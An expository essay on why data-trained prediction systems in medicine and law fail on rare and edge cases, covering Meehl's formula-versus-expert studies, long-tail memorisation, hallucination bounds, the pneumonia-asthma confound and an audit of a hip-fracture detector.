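# Rare cases and the limits of data-trained AI in law and medicine

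## Statistical prediction, expert judgement and the case that does not fit

A data-trained system is software whose behaviour comes from past examples instead of hand-written rules. Hospitals use these systems to look for fractures and tumours on scans, insurers to estimate how long a patient will need care, and courts to estimate the risk that a defendant will miss trial. Many are very accurate on average but can still fail badly on an edge case, which is a case unlike most of the examples. An experienced doctor or judge could step in when a case looks different. Psychologists were debating whether that helps long before this software existed, and their findings have mostly gone against the experts.

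### How a system is fitted and scored

Developers start with past cases whose outcomes they know, such as ten thousand X-rays, each labelled with whether the patient really had a fracture. They choose a formula with adjustable numbers (a handful in a simple risk score, billions in a large neural network), and a computer changes those numbers until the formula's outputs match the known outcomes as closely as possible. A close match proves little, because a formula with enough adjustable numbers can reproduce the quirks of one collection. So the developers leave some cases out of the fitting and test the finished system only on these held-out cases. They usually come from the same hospitals and years as the rest, so whatever is rare in the fitting data is rare in the test too.

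Several measures describe the result. Suppose a system screens 10,000 people for a disease that 100 of them have (the counts are invented):

| | Have the disease | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System raises an alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| System clears the person | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate is how common the disease is before anyone knows anything about the individual, here 1%. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system catches, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom it correctly clears, here 9,405 of 9,900, or 95%. Overall the system is right about 95% of the time, but software that cleared everybody would be right 99% of the time and find no cases. Only 90 of the system's 585 alarms are correct, about 15%.

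Most systems produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. A lower threshold catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms. The AUC (area under the curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. According to the guidance in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI to support medical decisions* (2024), a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a model with no predictive ability has an AUC of 0.5.

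Sensitivity depends only on the people who have the disease, and specificity only on those who do not. If only the ratio of sick to healthy people changes, both stay the same, and so does the AUC, as *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) notes in reviewing these measures. However, the proportion of alarms that are correct does change. If 1,000 of the 10,000 people were sick, the same system would raise 900 correct alarms and 450 false ones, so two in three alarms would be correct.

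That stability lasts only while the mix of cases among sick people stays the same. Suppose five of the 100 have an unusual form of the disease and the system misses all five. Its sensitivity is still 90%, but its subgroup error, the error rate within that one kind of case, is 100%. None of the headline figures show this.

### Three kinds of edge case

Some cases are unusual because the condition itself is rare. The system was trained on few or no examples of it, and more examples would help if anyone could find them.

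Other cases are rare because their features, though common individually, seldom occur together. Examples of such combinations run out much faster than intuition suggests. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, the psychologists Grove and Meehl (1996) point out that ten yes-or-no factors divide people into 1,024 groups. Three thousand past cases would average about three per group, and many groups would have none.

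In the remaining kind of case, the system never receives the decisive fact, because nobody recorded it or the form had no box for it. More data in the same format will not help, because two people with opposite outcomes have identical records. A person who can look at the patient or question the defendant has the clearest advantage in these cases.

Grove and Meehl firmly favour formulas, but they argue that such cases matter despite being rare. A wrong guess matters to the particular patient, and many different facts, each seldom seen, may together affect a sizeable share of patients. Statisticians call this pattern a long tail.

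### Formulas against experts

The earliest comparison that Grove and Meehl know of is a parole study of 3,000 men released from Illinois prisons, published in 1928 by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. He took 21 facts about each man, such as the type of offence and previous convictions, and counted how many were favourable. Twenty-one yes-or-no facts allow about two million combinations, far more than 3,000 men could cover, so adding them up was a sensible approach. The count worked well at the extremes. According to Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

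Prison psychiatrists had judged the same men. When two of them predicted success, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, against 76% for the count. When they predicted failure, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, against 69%. These figures come from Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, as excerpted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Recht gives 86% and 51% for the count instead, so the size of its advantage is uncertain. Unlike the count, the psychiatrists could label a man doubtful and make no prediction.

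In his book, Meehl asked more generally whether an expert weighing the facts about a person in the head predicts better than a formula combining the same facts mechanically. He found between 16 and 20 usable studies, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the expert or better. His conclusion was cautious because nearly all the studies predicted one of three things (success in training, return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis), and little was known about how skilled the experts were.

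In 2000, William Grove and four colleagues published a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, whose main results Grove and Meehl had reported in 1996. It covered 136 studies of health or human behaviour, each with at least one human prediction and one mechanical one. They counted one method as clearly more accurate only if the gap was roughly as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. Mechanical prediction was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the experts were in 8, and neither was in the other 64. The eight studies that favoured the experts had no subject or profession in common. Experience and years of training made little difference to how well experts did compared with mechanical prediction.

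In most of the studies the experts had all the information the formula used and more, and the extra information probably helped them sometimes. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, discuss a few medical exceptions, including a study in which an intensive care specialist predicted patients' outcomes better than a scoring system called APACHE-II. The specialist had taken a history and examined each patient, and may have noticed something that the score left out. Facts known only to the clinician at the bedside can later be recorded, so that a formula can use them too. A later version of the score, APACHE-III, predicted survival better than such judgements did.

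*Clinical Expertise and the Limits of Explicit Knowledge* (2012) objects that these contests took place in the laboratory and tested single, discrete decisions, unlike clinical work. That is not true of all of them. Dawes and colleagues describe a study of 743 real parole decisions in Pennsylvania, in which the interviewers' ratings had almost no relation to what the parolees did over the next year. The largest correlation was 0.06, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A formula using three facts from the record reached 0.22. The formula did better than the interviewers, but a correlation of 0.22 is too weak to make it accurate or reliable.

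### The broken leg

Meehl had already recognised the best argument for the experts in 1954, and he supplied its standard example. A sociologist has a sound formula for predicting who will go to the cinema, and it gives a certain professor an 84% chance of going on Friday night. Then the sociologist learns that the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Anyone would now drop the prediction. This story gave rise to the term "broken-leg case", which means a case where a single rare and decisive fact makes a sound statistical prediction wrong.

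A person can see the broken leg, but people find too many such exceptions. Grove and Meehl show this with simple arithmetic. Where expert and formula agree, they are right equally often, so any difference in accuracy comes from the cases in which the expert overrides the formula. If those overrides were right more often than wrong, the expert would be more accurate overall. Experts almost never are, so their overrides cannot usually be right more often than wrong.

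If a formula gets 700 of 1,000 yes-or-no predictions right and an expert overrides 100 of them, exactly one of the two is right in each override. The total number of correct predictions rises to 720 if the expert is right in 60 overrides, and falls to 680 if the expert is right in 40. Grove and Meehl conclude that overrides "tend to be incorrect". This slightly overstates their evidence, because nearly half of their studies were ties, which is what one would expect if overrides were right about half the time.

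Many disagreements between an expert and a formula have nothing to do with broken legs, the rare but decisive facts that the formula leaves out. The expert may give the same facts worse weights, or weigh them differently from one day to the next. Suppose that 20 of 100 overrides rest on a real broken leg, and the expert is right in 18 of them, while the other 80 come from inconsistency, and the expert is right in 30. The expert is then right in 48 overrides and wrong in 52, finishing slightly behind the formula despite being excellent at recognising broken legs, the skill that experts claim to have. Forbidding broken-leg overrides would make this expert less accurate, since they correct 18 of the formula's errors and introduce only 2.

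In a 1957 article, Meehl asked, "When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?" Grove and Meehl suggested in 1996 that, if research showed that some overrides improve on the formula, experts should override it only occasionally, for clear-cut reasons and with a high threshold. Meehl's example of a broken leg meets that standard because anyone can check the break and everyone agrees that a man in a hip cast is unlikely to go out for the evening. A parole board's sense that a prisoner has changed meets neither condition. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the good overrides from the rest, but research on bail judges and child-protection screeners has since begun to measure the effects of overrides.

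Robyn Dawes, a psychologist then at the University of Oregon, came upon a neat example of an apparent broken leg in graduate admissions. Dawes had found that a cut-off based on grades and test scores could remove 55% of the applicants whom the committee went on to reject, without removing anyone it accepted. The following year Dawes told the other members that the cut-off was in force, then quietly passed them any applicant below it who seemed to have some special strength. Dawes and colleagues report that nobody noticed, and that none of these applicants got a rating high enough to have a chance. For every one of them there was somebody above the line with a comparable strength. The special quality was real enough, but it was not rare. (The test shows what the committee preferred; it cannot show how the rejected applicants would have done.)

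### A contest scored on averages

Recht, a computer scientist, accepts this record and asks why it is so one-sided. The answer offered is that the rules of the contest nearly settle the result. There must be a short list of possible outcomes, the facts must be in a form that a machine can read, and the judges must score both sides on their average over many cases. Group people by their record *x*. Let *n*ₓ be the number of people with that record, out of *N* in all, and *q*ₓ the share of them for whom the event happens. If *S* is the penalty for a prediction *p*, the average penalty is

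$$\sum_x \frac{n_x}{N}\Big[q_x\,S(p(x),1) + (1-q_x)\,S(p(x),0)\Big]$$

The sum includes nothing about an individual except the record, so the best prediction for each group depends only on the group's rate and the chosen penalty. If the penalty is the squared error, the best prediction is *q*ₓ. For people with the professor's record, that is 84% every Friday, including the Friday of the hip cast. The prediction is badly wrong that night, but it is still the best one available from the record. Recht calls this metrical determinism, meaning that once people have agreed on the measure, the best procedure follows from it.

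This explains a good deal, but not everything. The derivation compares rules that use the same record, whereas in most of the 136 studies the experts had information beyond the record. They could therefore have outperformed the statistical methods, but they seldom did. Part of the reason must be that they weighed information inconsistently, which no choice of scoring rule would correct.

Recht's argument is stronger against how people use the finding than against the finding itself. Meehl never proposed doing without clinicians and thought them indispensable for open-ended questions. Anyone who relies on a formula also assumes that the future will resemble the past, and Recht notes that medical risk scores go out of date within years but may stay unchanged for decades. Practitioners who routinely defer to software may lose the skill to notice an exception. A person affected by a decision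 also has little reason to care how well a formula performs on average.

Meehl argued in 1954 that when an expert insists a case is an exception to a statistical prediction, we should count how often the expert has been right when saying so. He meant this as a warning, and his book ends with the claim that "always the actuary will have the final word", but the test is fair and an expert can pass it. It requires knowing who recognised the exception and from what fact, and how many correct predictions the same person or policy overturned. Stories of a doctor catching a machine's mistake nearly always explain who caught it and how, but leave out how many correct predictions were overturned.

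## Why systems trained on examples do badly on rare cases

Data-trained systems fail on rare cases for several separate reasons, and fixing one may not fix another. The simplest is that developers fit a system by reducing its average error over all the training cases, and rare cases count for very little in that average.

### What an average rewards

If a condition appears in 1 of every 100,000 records, a million records contain ten examples of it. A system that misses all ten loses 0.001 percentage points of accuracy, and it would gain more by correcting eleven mistakes about a common condition. Training adjusts the system in the ways that most improve its average accuracy, which nearly always means improving on common cases.

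A system can sometimes get a better average score by ignoring a rare condition. Suppose a faint mark appears on the scans of all ten patients with the condition and of 40 healthy people. Raising an alarm at every mark would fix ten errors and create 40. A doctor might be glad to examine 50 people to find ten with a treatable disease, but a system scored on accuracy does better if it never raises the alarm. Developers can avoid this by having the system output a probability, here 20%, and letting somebody else choose how high it must be to raise an alarm, but the system still has to estimate that probability from only ten examples of the condition.

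### Base rates and decisive signs

Even a good sign of a rare disease usually turns up in someone who does not have it. Suppose that 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, that 90% of those who have it show a certain sign, and that 1% of everyone else shows it too. Among a million people, 100 have the disease and 90 of them show the sign. So do 9,999 of the 999,900 others. The chance that a person with the sign has the disease is

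$$\frac{90}{90+9{,}999}\approx 0.9\%$$

The sign makes the disease about 90 times more likely, but the disease is still very unlikely. When a disease is rare, the probability that someone with the sign has it depends mostly on how seldom healthy people show the sign. A more sensitive sign would hardly help, since the probability would rise only to 1% even if all 100 patients showed it. But if only one healthy person in a million showed the sign, there would be about one false alarm for the 90 true cases, and the probability would be about 99%.

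A person may have an advantage over a system when a single sign can decide the case. Formulas combine ordinary signs at least as well as experts do. Even many ordinary signs together are unlikely to settle a one-in-10,000 question, but one decisive sign can, as the hip cast does for Meehl's professor. A system can learn a decisive sign too, if the record has a place for it and enough training cases include it. The person does better when the sign is missing from the records, or too rare in them, and the person knows from another source that it is decisive.

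Doctors seldom know from counting how rare a sign is in healthy people, since nobody has examined millions of them for it. They usually trust the sign because they understand what causes it, and they can be wrong. If a doctor believes that one healthy person in a million shows the sign and the true figure is one in a thousand, the probability of disease is about 8%, so the doctor's confident diagnosis is wrong more than nine times in ten. Such errors would help explain why experts find too many broken legs.

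### The long tail

The long tail can include most people. If 20 independent traits are each unusual in 5% of people, the chance of being ordinary in all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so about 64% of people are unusual in at least one. Real traits tend to occur together, which lowers the 64%. Particular combinations of traits are rarer still, as Grove and Meehl's arithmetic showed.

A training set will contain many kinds of case exactly once. Statisticians used to advise keeping a formula too simple to fit single odd examples, since these might well be errors. Modern neural networks do fit such examples. They often get 95–100% of their training examples right but only 50–80% of new ones, so they must have memorised many individual answers. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) offers a theory of why memorising helps.

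In the theory, every category is a mixture of many subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for instance, include many species, photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. A subpopulation that appears once among *n* examples may be an outlier so rare that nothing like it will turn up again, and memorising it then gains almost nothing. But it may also make up about one in *n* of all cases, and then memorising that single example improves predictions for the whole subpopulation. One example is not enough to distinguish the two, so the best a system can do is memorise both.

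Feldman calls an answer memorised if the system gets an example right when the example is in the training data and probably would not if developers removed it and fitted the system again. The main result puts a price on failing to fit these examples:

$$\text{error}\;\ge\;\text{lowest possible error}+\tau_1\times(\text{once-seen examples not fitted})$$

Here τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once. Feldman considers a case with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, in which the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their subpopulation. Each of these that the system fails to fit adds at least 0.47/50,000 to its error, and generally failing to fit them lowers accuracy by about 7 percentage points.

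A system that memorises its examples must still guess when it meets a kind of case it has never seen. By a rule that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of examples seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next case will be of an unseen kind. In the same example, that chance is about 17%. A blind guess among ten categories is wrong nine times out of ten, so even the best possible system is wrong about 15% of the time.

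Some evidence comes from training methods that protect privacy by limiting how much any single record can influence the system. Feldman cites a study in which such a method reached 98% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 99.2% without the protection, and 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, compared with 92.8%. According to Feldman, the theory also explains why the loss of accuracy can be larger for less common groups. This is a problem in medicine, where the records most in need of protection may belong to patients with rare conditions. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), later experiments with images and text support the theory, but it is unclear how far some of the theoretical work applies to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised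 examples may even help with unfamiliar combinations of rare features.

A system that memorises rare cases will also memorise errors. According to *SoK* (2023), a mislabelled example is statistically indistinguishable during training from a useful example of a rare group. If a hospital has recorded one patient's rare disease wrongly, the system will memorise the mistake.

### Facts that appear only once

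Turing's rule also has a consequence for language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and answer questions in words. These models sometimes produce plausible false statements, called hallucinations. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that, for a certain kind of fact, the rate of false statements after the first stage of training is at least roughly the share of facts that appeared exactly once in the training text.

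Their example is birthdays. Suppose 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once. By Turing's rule, about 20% of the birthday statements in new text of the same kind would concern birthdays that the training text never mentioned. Pretraining, the first stage of training, fits the model to produce statements about as often as they occur in real text, so about 20% of its birthday statements will also concern birthdays it has never seen. For each person, 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong, so nearly all of these statements will be false, even if the training text contains no errors.

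The exact limit includes some corrections. If *s* is the share of training examples that are the only one of their kind and *N* is the number of examples, then with at least 99% probability

$$\text{rate of false statements}\;\ge\; s-\frac{2}{364}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}-\delta$$

The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of the text. With *s* at 20% and a billion examples, the other two corrections subtract about one percentage point, leaving a limit of 19% minus δ. Country capitals appear repeatedly in training text, so the limit for them is zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

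In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship on very simple language models, each trained on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts that appeared once in training rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. This was half the rise that the share alone would suggest, but δ also grew, which the limit allows for.

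The proof covers only arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody could work out from a pattern. Many symptoms of a rare disease follow from what the disease does to the body, so a model may get them right by analogy with better-known diseases. The proof also doesn't explain why models invent books, articles and court cases, because references to publications tend to appear more than once in the training data. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which gave the first version of the result, notes this limit. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models make these errors because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

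The limit also doesn't bind a finished product. After pretraining, developers can train a model to answer "I don't know", which makes δ large and false statements rarer. The model still lacks the fact, but the user has some warning. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. In an experiment with 4,326 factual questions, they had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from 28% to 9% and correct ones from 71% to 61%. A ranking by accuracy would put the more cautious version lower, though most patients and clients would presumably prefer it.

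### Records that already include the treatment

A system can also fail on patients of a kind it has seen many times. In the mid-1990s, researchers in the United States trained several systems to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes the project. The most accurate system was a neural network, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each fact about a patient a weight and adds up the results.

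A less accurate system, trained on the same data, produced rules that people could read. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that when the researchers asked the project's doctors about the rule, the doctors said the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually admitted such patients at once, possibly straight to intensive care, and people with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. This early and aggressive treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general.

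Suppose that 5% of the patients with asthma die if they get intensive care immediately, and 25% die without it. If the hospital has been giving them intensive care, a system trained on its records will predict a 5% risk of death for them. That prediction is accurate only if they keep getting intensive care. If the hospital starts treating everyone with a predicted risk below 8% at home, the patients with asthma will be sent home and their risk of death will rise to 25%.

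Asthma is common, but these records included few patients with asthma and pneumonia whom doctors had sent home. The system would have created many more of these edge cases. An ordinary test could not have exposed the problem, because the held-out patients with asthma had received the same care, so the dangerous rule made predictions for them more accurate. Bail records have a similar gap, since a defendant in jail has no opportunity to miss trial.

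The researchers could have corrected how the neural network handled asthma, but they could not see what else it had learned. It might have learned a similar pattern for pregnant women. They decided not to use it on patients and chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but the association was in a single weight that anyone could change.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a newer kind of model that draws a separate curve for each fact about the patient and adds the curves up, along with terms for a few pairs of facts. The dataset had 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) had died. The new model's AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, so making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy here. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the model showed two more that the original project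 had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect the cause was again earlier and more aggressive care. They also found that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, apparently because staff had entered every normal rate as zero.

Caruana argues that deleting asthma from the data does not reliably fix the problem, because other facts in the record, such as wheezing, would still partly identify the same patients. It is better to keep asthma in the data while fitting the model, so that its own term absorbs the effect, and then edit that term. Somebody has to choose the new value, because it cannot be estimated from the records. Estimating it by experiment would mean sending patients with asthma home at random, which would be unethical. An insurer forecasting its costs should leave the term unedited, because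 its customers with asthma will keep getting the better care.

The case is good evidence that people can catch an error that does not show up in accuracy figures. They caught it because one system's rule happened to be readable, and they missed at least two patterns that looked much the same. The accounts include no examples of surprising but sound rules that the doctors rejected, so the case cannot show how reliable such checks are. The harm was also only predicted, since no hospital used the neural network.

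### How many patients a test needs

Ordinary testing is weak for a more basic reason too. Suppose a system has handled *n* cases of some kind without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time is the solution of

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

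The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three: after *n* cases with no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations without a single death or complication. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. They found that the true risk could have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or even 12 in 100, depending on the series.

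For a system that screens people for disease, the *n* that matters is the number of patients with the rare subtype. Thirty of them, all detected, show that the system misses at most about 10% of such patients. To bring that down to 1% takes 300. Finding them by screening takes far more people:

| How common the subtype is | Screened to find 30 patients (at most 10% missed) | Screened to find 300 patients (at most 1% missed) |
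|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 60,000 | 600,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3 million | 30 million |

These are average numbers, and they assume the system makes no mistakes. A system that misses 5% of the subtype has about a 21% chance of getting through 30 patients without a miss. If it misses one, it takes about 47 patients in total to support the same 10% limit.

Developers can avoid most of the screening by collecting known cases from specialist hospitals. But these collections include only cases that a doctor recognised, so they may leave out the patients who are hardest to diagnose. This approach also works only for subtypes that somebody has already named.

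### What the remedies can mend

The most direct answer to the problem of averages is reweighting, which means counting each rare example many times during training. With a weight of 1,000, a condition found in 1 of 100,000 records counts about as much as one found in 1 of 100, so the system can no longer ignore it without noticeably raising its training error. But reweighting adds no new patients. A million records would still include only about ten people with the condition, and if most of them happened to be young, the system may learn to associate the disease with youth. Reweighting also amplifies mistakes in the records. If 1 in 10,000 records wrongly lists the condition, there are about 100 false examples to ten true ones, and the weight multiplies both. Finally, reweighting inflates the probabilities that the system reports for the condition, so developers have to correct them for the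 real base rate.

Miao and Kearns tried a version of this on language models. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples cut false statements by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight set-ups. Repetition makes the model overconfident about statements it has already seen, so it produces fewer new ones, but it does not learn any more rare facts. Removing rare facts from the training text would also have a drawback, because new true statements, like false ones, come from outside the training data. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained language models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and found that models trained on a larger share of facts seen only once made more correct discoveries.

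More data is the better remedy when the condition is rare and its signs are in the records. Collecting a thousand examples of a condition found in 1 of 100,000 records takes about 100 million records, more than any single hospital has. More data also reduces the share of new cases that are of an unseen kind. On the assumptions of Feldman's example, that share would be about 37% after 5,000 examples, 17% after 50,000 and 2% after 500,000. This improvement depends on there being only 50,000 kinds of case, and combinations of traits have no such limit. More data also cannot correct a misleading pattern. More pneumonia records from the same hospitals would only have made the asthma rule look better established.

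Broad pretraining makes up for the scarcity of records on rare diseases by drawing on medical writing, which does not cover diseases in proportion to how many patients have them, as hospital records do. A textbook may give a chapter to a disease that affects one person in 100,000, and doctors publish reports of single patients because those patients are unusual. A disease with ten examples in a million records may therefore appear in thousands of articles. The articles also state which signs are decisive and why, so a language model does not have to infer them from ten patients. Similarly, an odd but famous legal judgment may appear in many textbooks and later rulings.

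Training text also has a long tail of subjects that appear in few documents. A disease that few people have written about is rare for a language model however many patients have it, and a county court's ruling may exist in a single document. *PhantomBench* (2026) reviews research showing that the rarer a concept is in the training text, the more likely a model is to make things up about it, and names healthcare and law as fields where this is a particular worry. Making models larger has improved their average performance, but *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports persistent failures on rare and specialised knowledge.

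A model may fail to produce a fact it has learned. *PretrainRL* (2026) gives the example of the question "What is Yungay the capital of?" The right answer, Yungay Province, ranked 29th among the model's candidates, with a probability of about 6 in 10³³. Additional training that made the common wrong answers less likely raised that probability substantially. A frequent association in the training text can also outweigh the evidence in the question itself, as *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes mathematically. A patient who looks like a textbook case apart from one detail is at risk from this error.

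More text cannot give a system a fact about a particular patient or defendant that nobody has written down. Developers can design a system to pass difficult cases to a person, which is known as deferral, but the system has to identify those cases from the same incomplete record.

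## A hip-fracture detector that beat radiologists and missed an obvious break

By 2017, researchers in Adelaide had trained a neural network to recognise broken hips, using Royal Adelaide Hospital X-rays from 2005 to 2015. The software is now old, but its developers examined its mistakes unusually closely. In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) tested it against radiologists, tried it at a second hospital and went through its errors one by one. They knew of no earlier published audit of a medical AI system.

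### The test against five radiologists

The training set had 45,786 images, each of a single hip, and 4,861 of them showed a fracture. The developers had first removed every image of a hip with metal from an earlier operation, 18,981 of 69,344 images (27%). Fractures near metal look different, and the finished system detects such hips and does not assess them. This is a simple form of deferral, and it works because metal is easy to see on an X-ray.

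The researchers randomly chose 200 broken and 200 unbroken hips from emergency patients whose images were not used in training. They determined which hips were broken from X-ray reports, later scans, surgical records and at least six months of follow-up. Five radiologists with a median of ten years' experience, three of them specialists in bones and joints, read the same images. The network's AUC was 0.994 and the radiologists' was 0.969. At its chosen threshold, a score of 0.62, the network found 191 of the 200 fractures and raised one false alarm. Every doctor in the study missed at least 11 fractures and raised at least five false alarms.

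The test put the doctors at some disadvantage. They had no patient histories, and they could rate a hip as definitely broken, probably broken, probably not broken or not broken. Only "definitely" counted as finding a fracture, so a doctor who suspected one and wanted another scan was marked as having missed it. When the researchers also counted suspected fractures, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985, with a margin of error that includes the network's 0.994. The network was clearly better at giving a definite answer from a single image, but it may not have been better at noticing that something was wrong.

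### Six hips with abnormal bone

The network made ten errors in 400 images (2.5%). When a radiologist reviewed the ten, hips with abnormal bone or joints appeared more often than expected. The researchers then checked all 400 images and found six such hips. Some had a severely deformed femoral head (the ball of the joint), and others had Paget's disease, which makes bone grow back enlarged and misshapen. The network got three of the six right, missed fractures in two, and raised its only false alarm of the test on the sixth. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) shows all six images.

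That is an error rate of 50%, but six cases say very little about the true rate. The rule of three covers only runs without a failure, but similar reasoning works here. The lowest plausible error rate *p* is the one at which three or more errors in six would happen only 2.5% of the time:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{6}\binom{6}{k}p^k(1-p)^{6-k}=0.025\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 0.12$$

Three is half of six, so the 95% interval is symmetric around 50% and runs from about 12% to 88%.

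It is easier to tell from the six cases that the network does worse on abnormal hips than to tell how much worse. If its error rate on them were the usual 2.5%, it would make three or more errors in six cases only about three times in 10,000. That figure overstates the evidence, because the radiologist found this group by looking at the errors, and any ten errors will have something in common. But even if there were a hundred groups of six that the radiologist might have noticed, the chance of such a result occurring by luck in at least one of them would be at most about 3%.

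Labelling more images could have narrowed the range. The 400 test images came from a larger set of 4,577. If abnormal hips were equally common in that set, it would contain about 70, enough to estimate an error rate near 50% to within about 12 percentage points. Liu and colleagues say that findings from small subgroups should lead to a larger test of this kind.

### A missed fracture and a perfect AUC

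More strangely, the network also missed a badly displaced fracture, in which the broken pieces of bone have moved well out of line. A doctor would consider this fracture easy to see. Yet the network's AUC for the 74 severely displaced fractures in the test was 1.000.

The network could miss a fracture and still have an AUC that rounds to 1.000, because the AUC depends on how the scores rank against each other and ignores the threshold. Suppose the missed fracture scored 0.5. That is below the threshold of 0.62, so the network did not flag it, but the fracture still ranked above nearly all the unbroken hips. It ranked below at least one, the hip that caused the false alarm. Pairing each of the 74 fractures with each of the 200 unbroken hips gives 14,800 comparisons, and getting one wrong gives an AUC of 0.99993.

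The researchers also made heat maps to estimate which parts of an image most affected the result. The network seemed to rely on the inner edge of the neck of the thigh bone. In an intact hip, this edge is part of a smooth curve called Shenton's line, which radiologists also check. In the missed case, the displaced pieces formed a similar curve, although the outer edge of the bone was plainly broken. If that explanation is right, this was an edge case with an unusual combination of features. But heat maps are unreliable, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that a single error is not enough to confirm the explanation.

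### The same threshold at Stanford

The network's most serious failure involved ordinary fractures. The researchers tested it on 81 hip images from Stanford University Medical Center in California, 40 of which showed fractures. Its AUC was 0.980, not significantly different from the Adelaide result. But at the same threshold of 0.62, the network found only 30 of the 40 fractures. Its sensitivity fell from 95.5% to 75.0%, which the researchers considered too low for clinical use.

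Again, the AUC did not reveal the problem. In a hypothetical case, a typical fracture scores 0.9 in Adelaide and 0.3 at Stanford, while a typical unbroken hip scores 0.01 in Adelaide and 0.00001 at Stanford. The network ranks the hips equally well in both places, but at Stanford the typical fracture is below the threshold.

Lowering the threshold to 0.0001 raised sensitivity to 97.4%, with a specificity of 87.8%. This made the network usable again, but with more false alarms. In Adelaide, about 14% of the emergency hip images showed a fracture, and the network's specificity on such a mix was 99.1%. Among 1,000 patients, that would mean about eight false alarms, compared with about 105 at 87.8%. The researchers also chose the new threshold after seeing the correct answers for the same 81 images, so it might do less well on new ones. Before using the network, a hospital would need to collect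 its own confirmed cases and set the threshold on those.

### Subgroups that nobody labelled

The training labels for the hip images recorded only whether there was a fracture. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines what can go wrong when one label covers several kinds of case. It uses "hidden stratification" to mean that the data contain unlabeled subgroups on which a system may perform much worse than it does overall.

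Their clearest example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air gets between the lung and the chest wall. They examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, whose AUC for collapsed lung was 0.87. A radiologist reviewed the cases it had missed and found that many had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to let the air out. In the test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain. The AUC was 0.94 for those and 0.77 for the rest. The share of alarms that were correct was 90% with a drain and 60% without.

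The network had partly learned to recognise the treatment. Like the pneumonia records, in which patients with asthma seemed safe, these X-rays reflected decisions doctors had already made. A patient with a drain has already been diagnosed and is usually out of danger, while an untreated collapsed lung can kill. The overall AUC therefore mostly reflected the network's performance on patients who no longer needed a detector.

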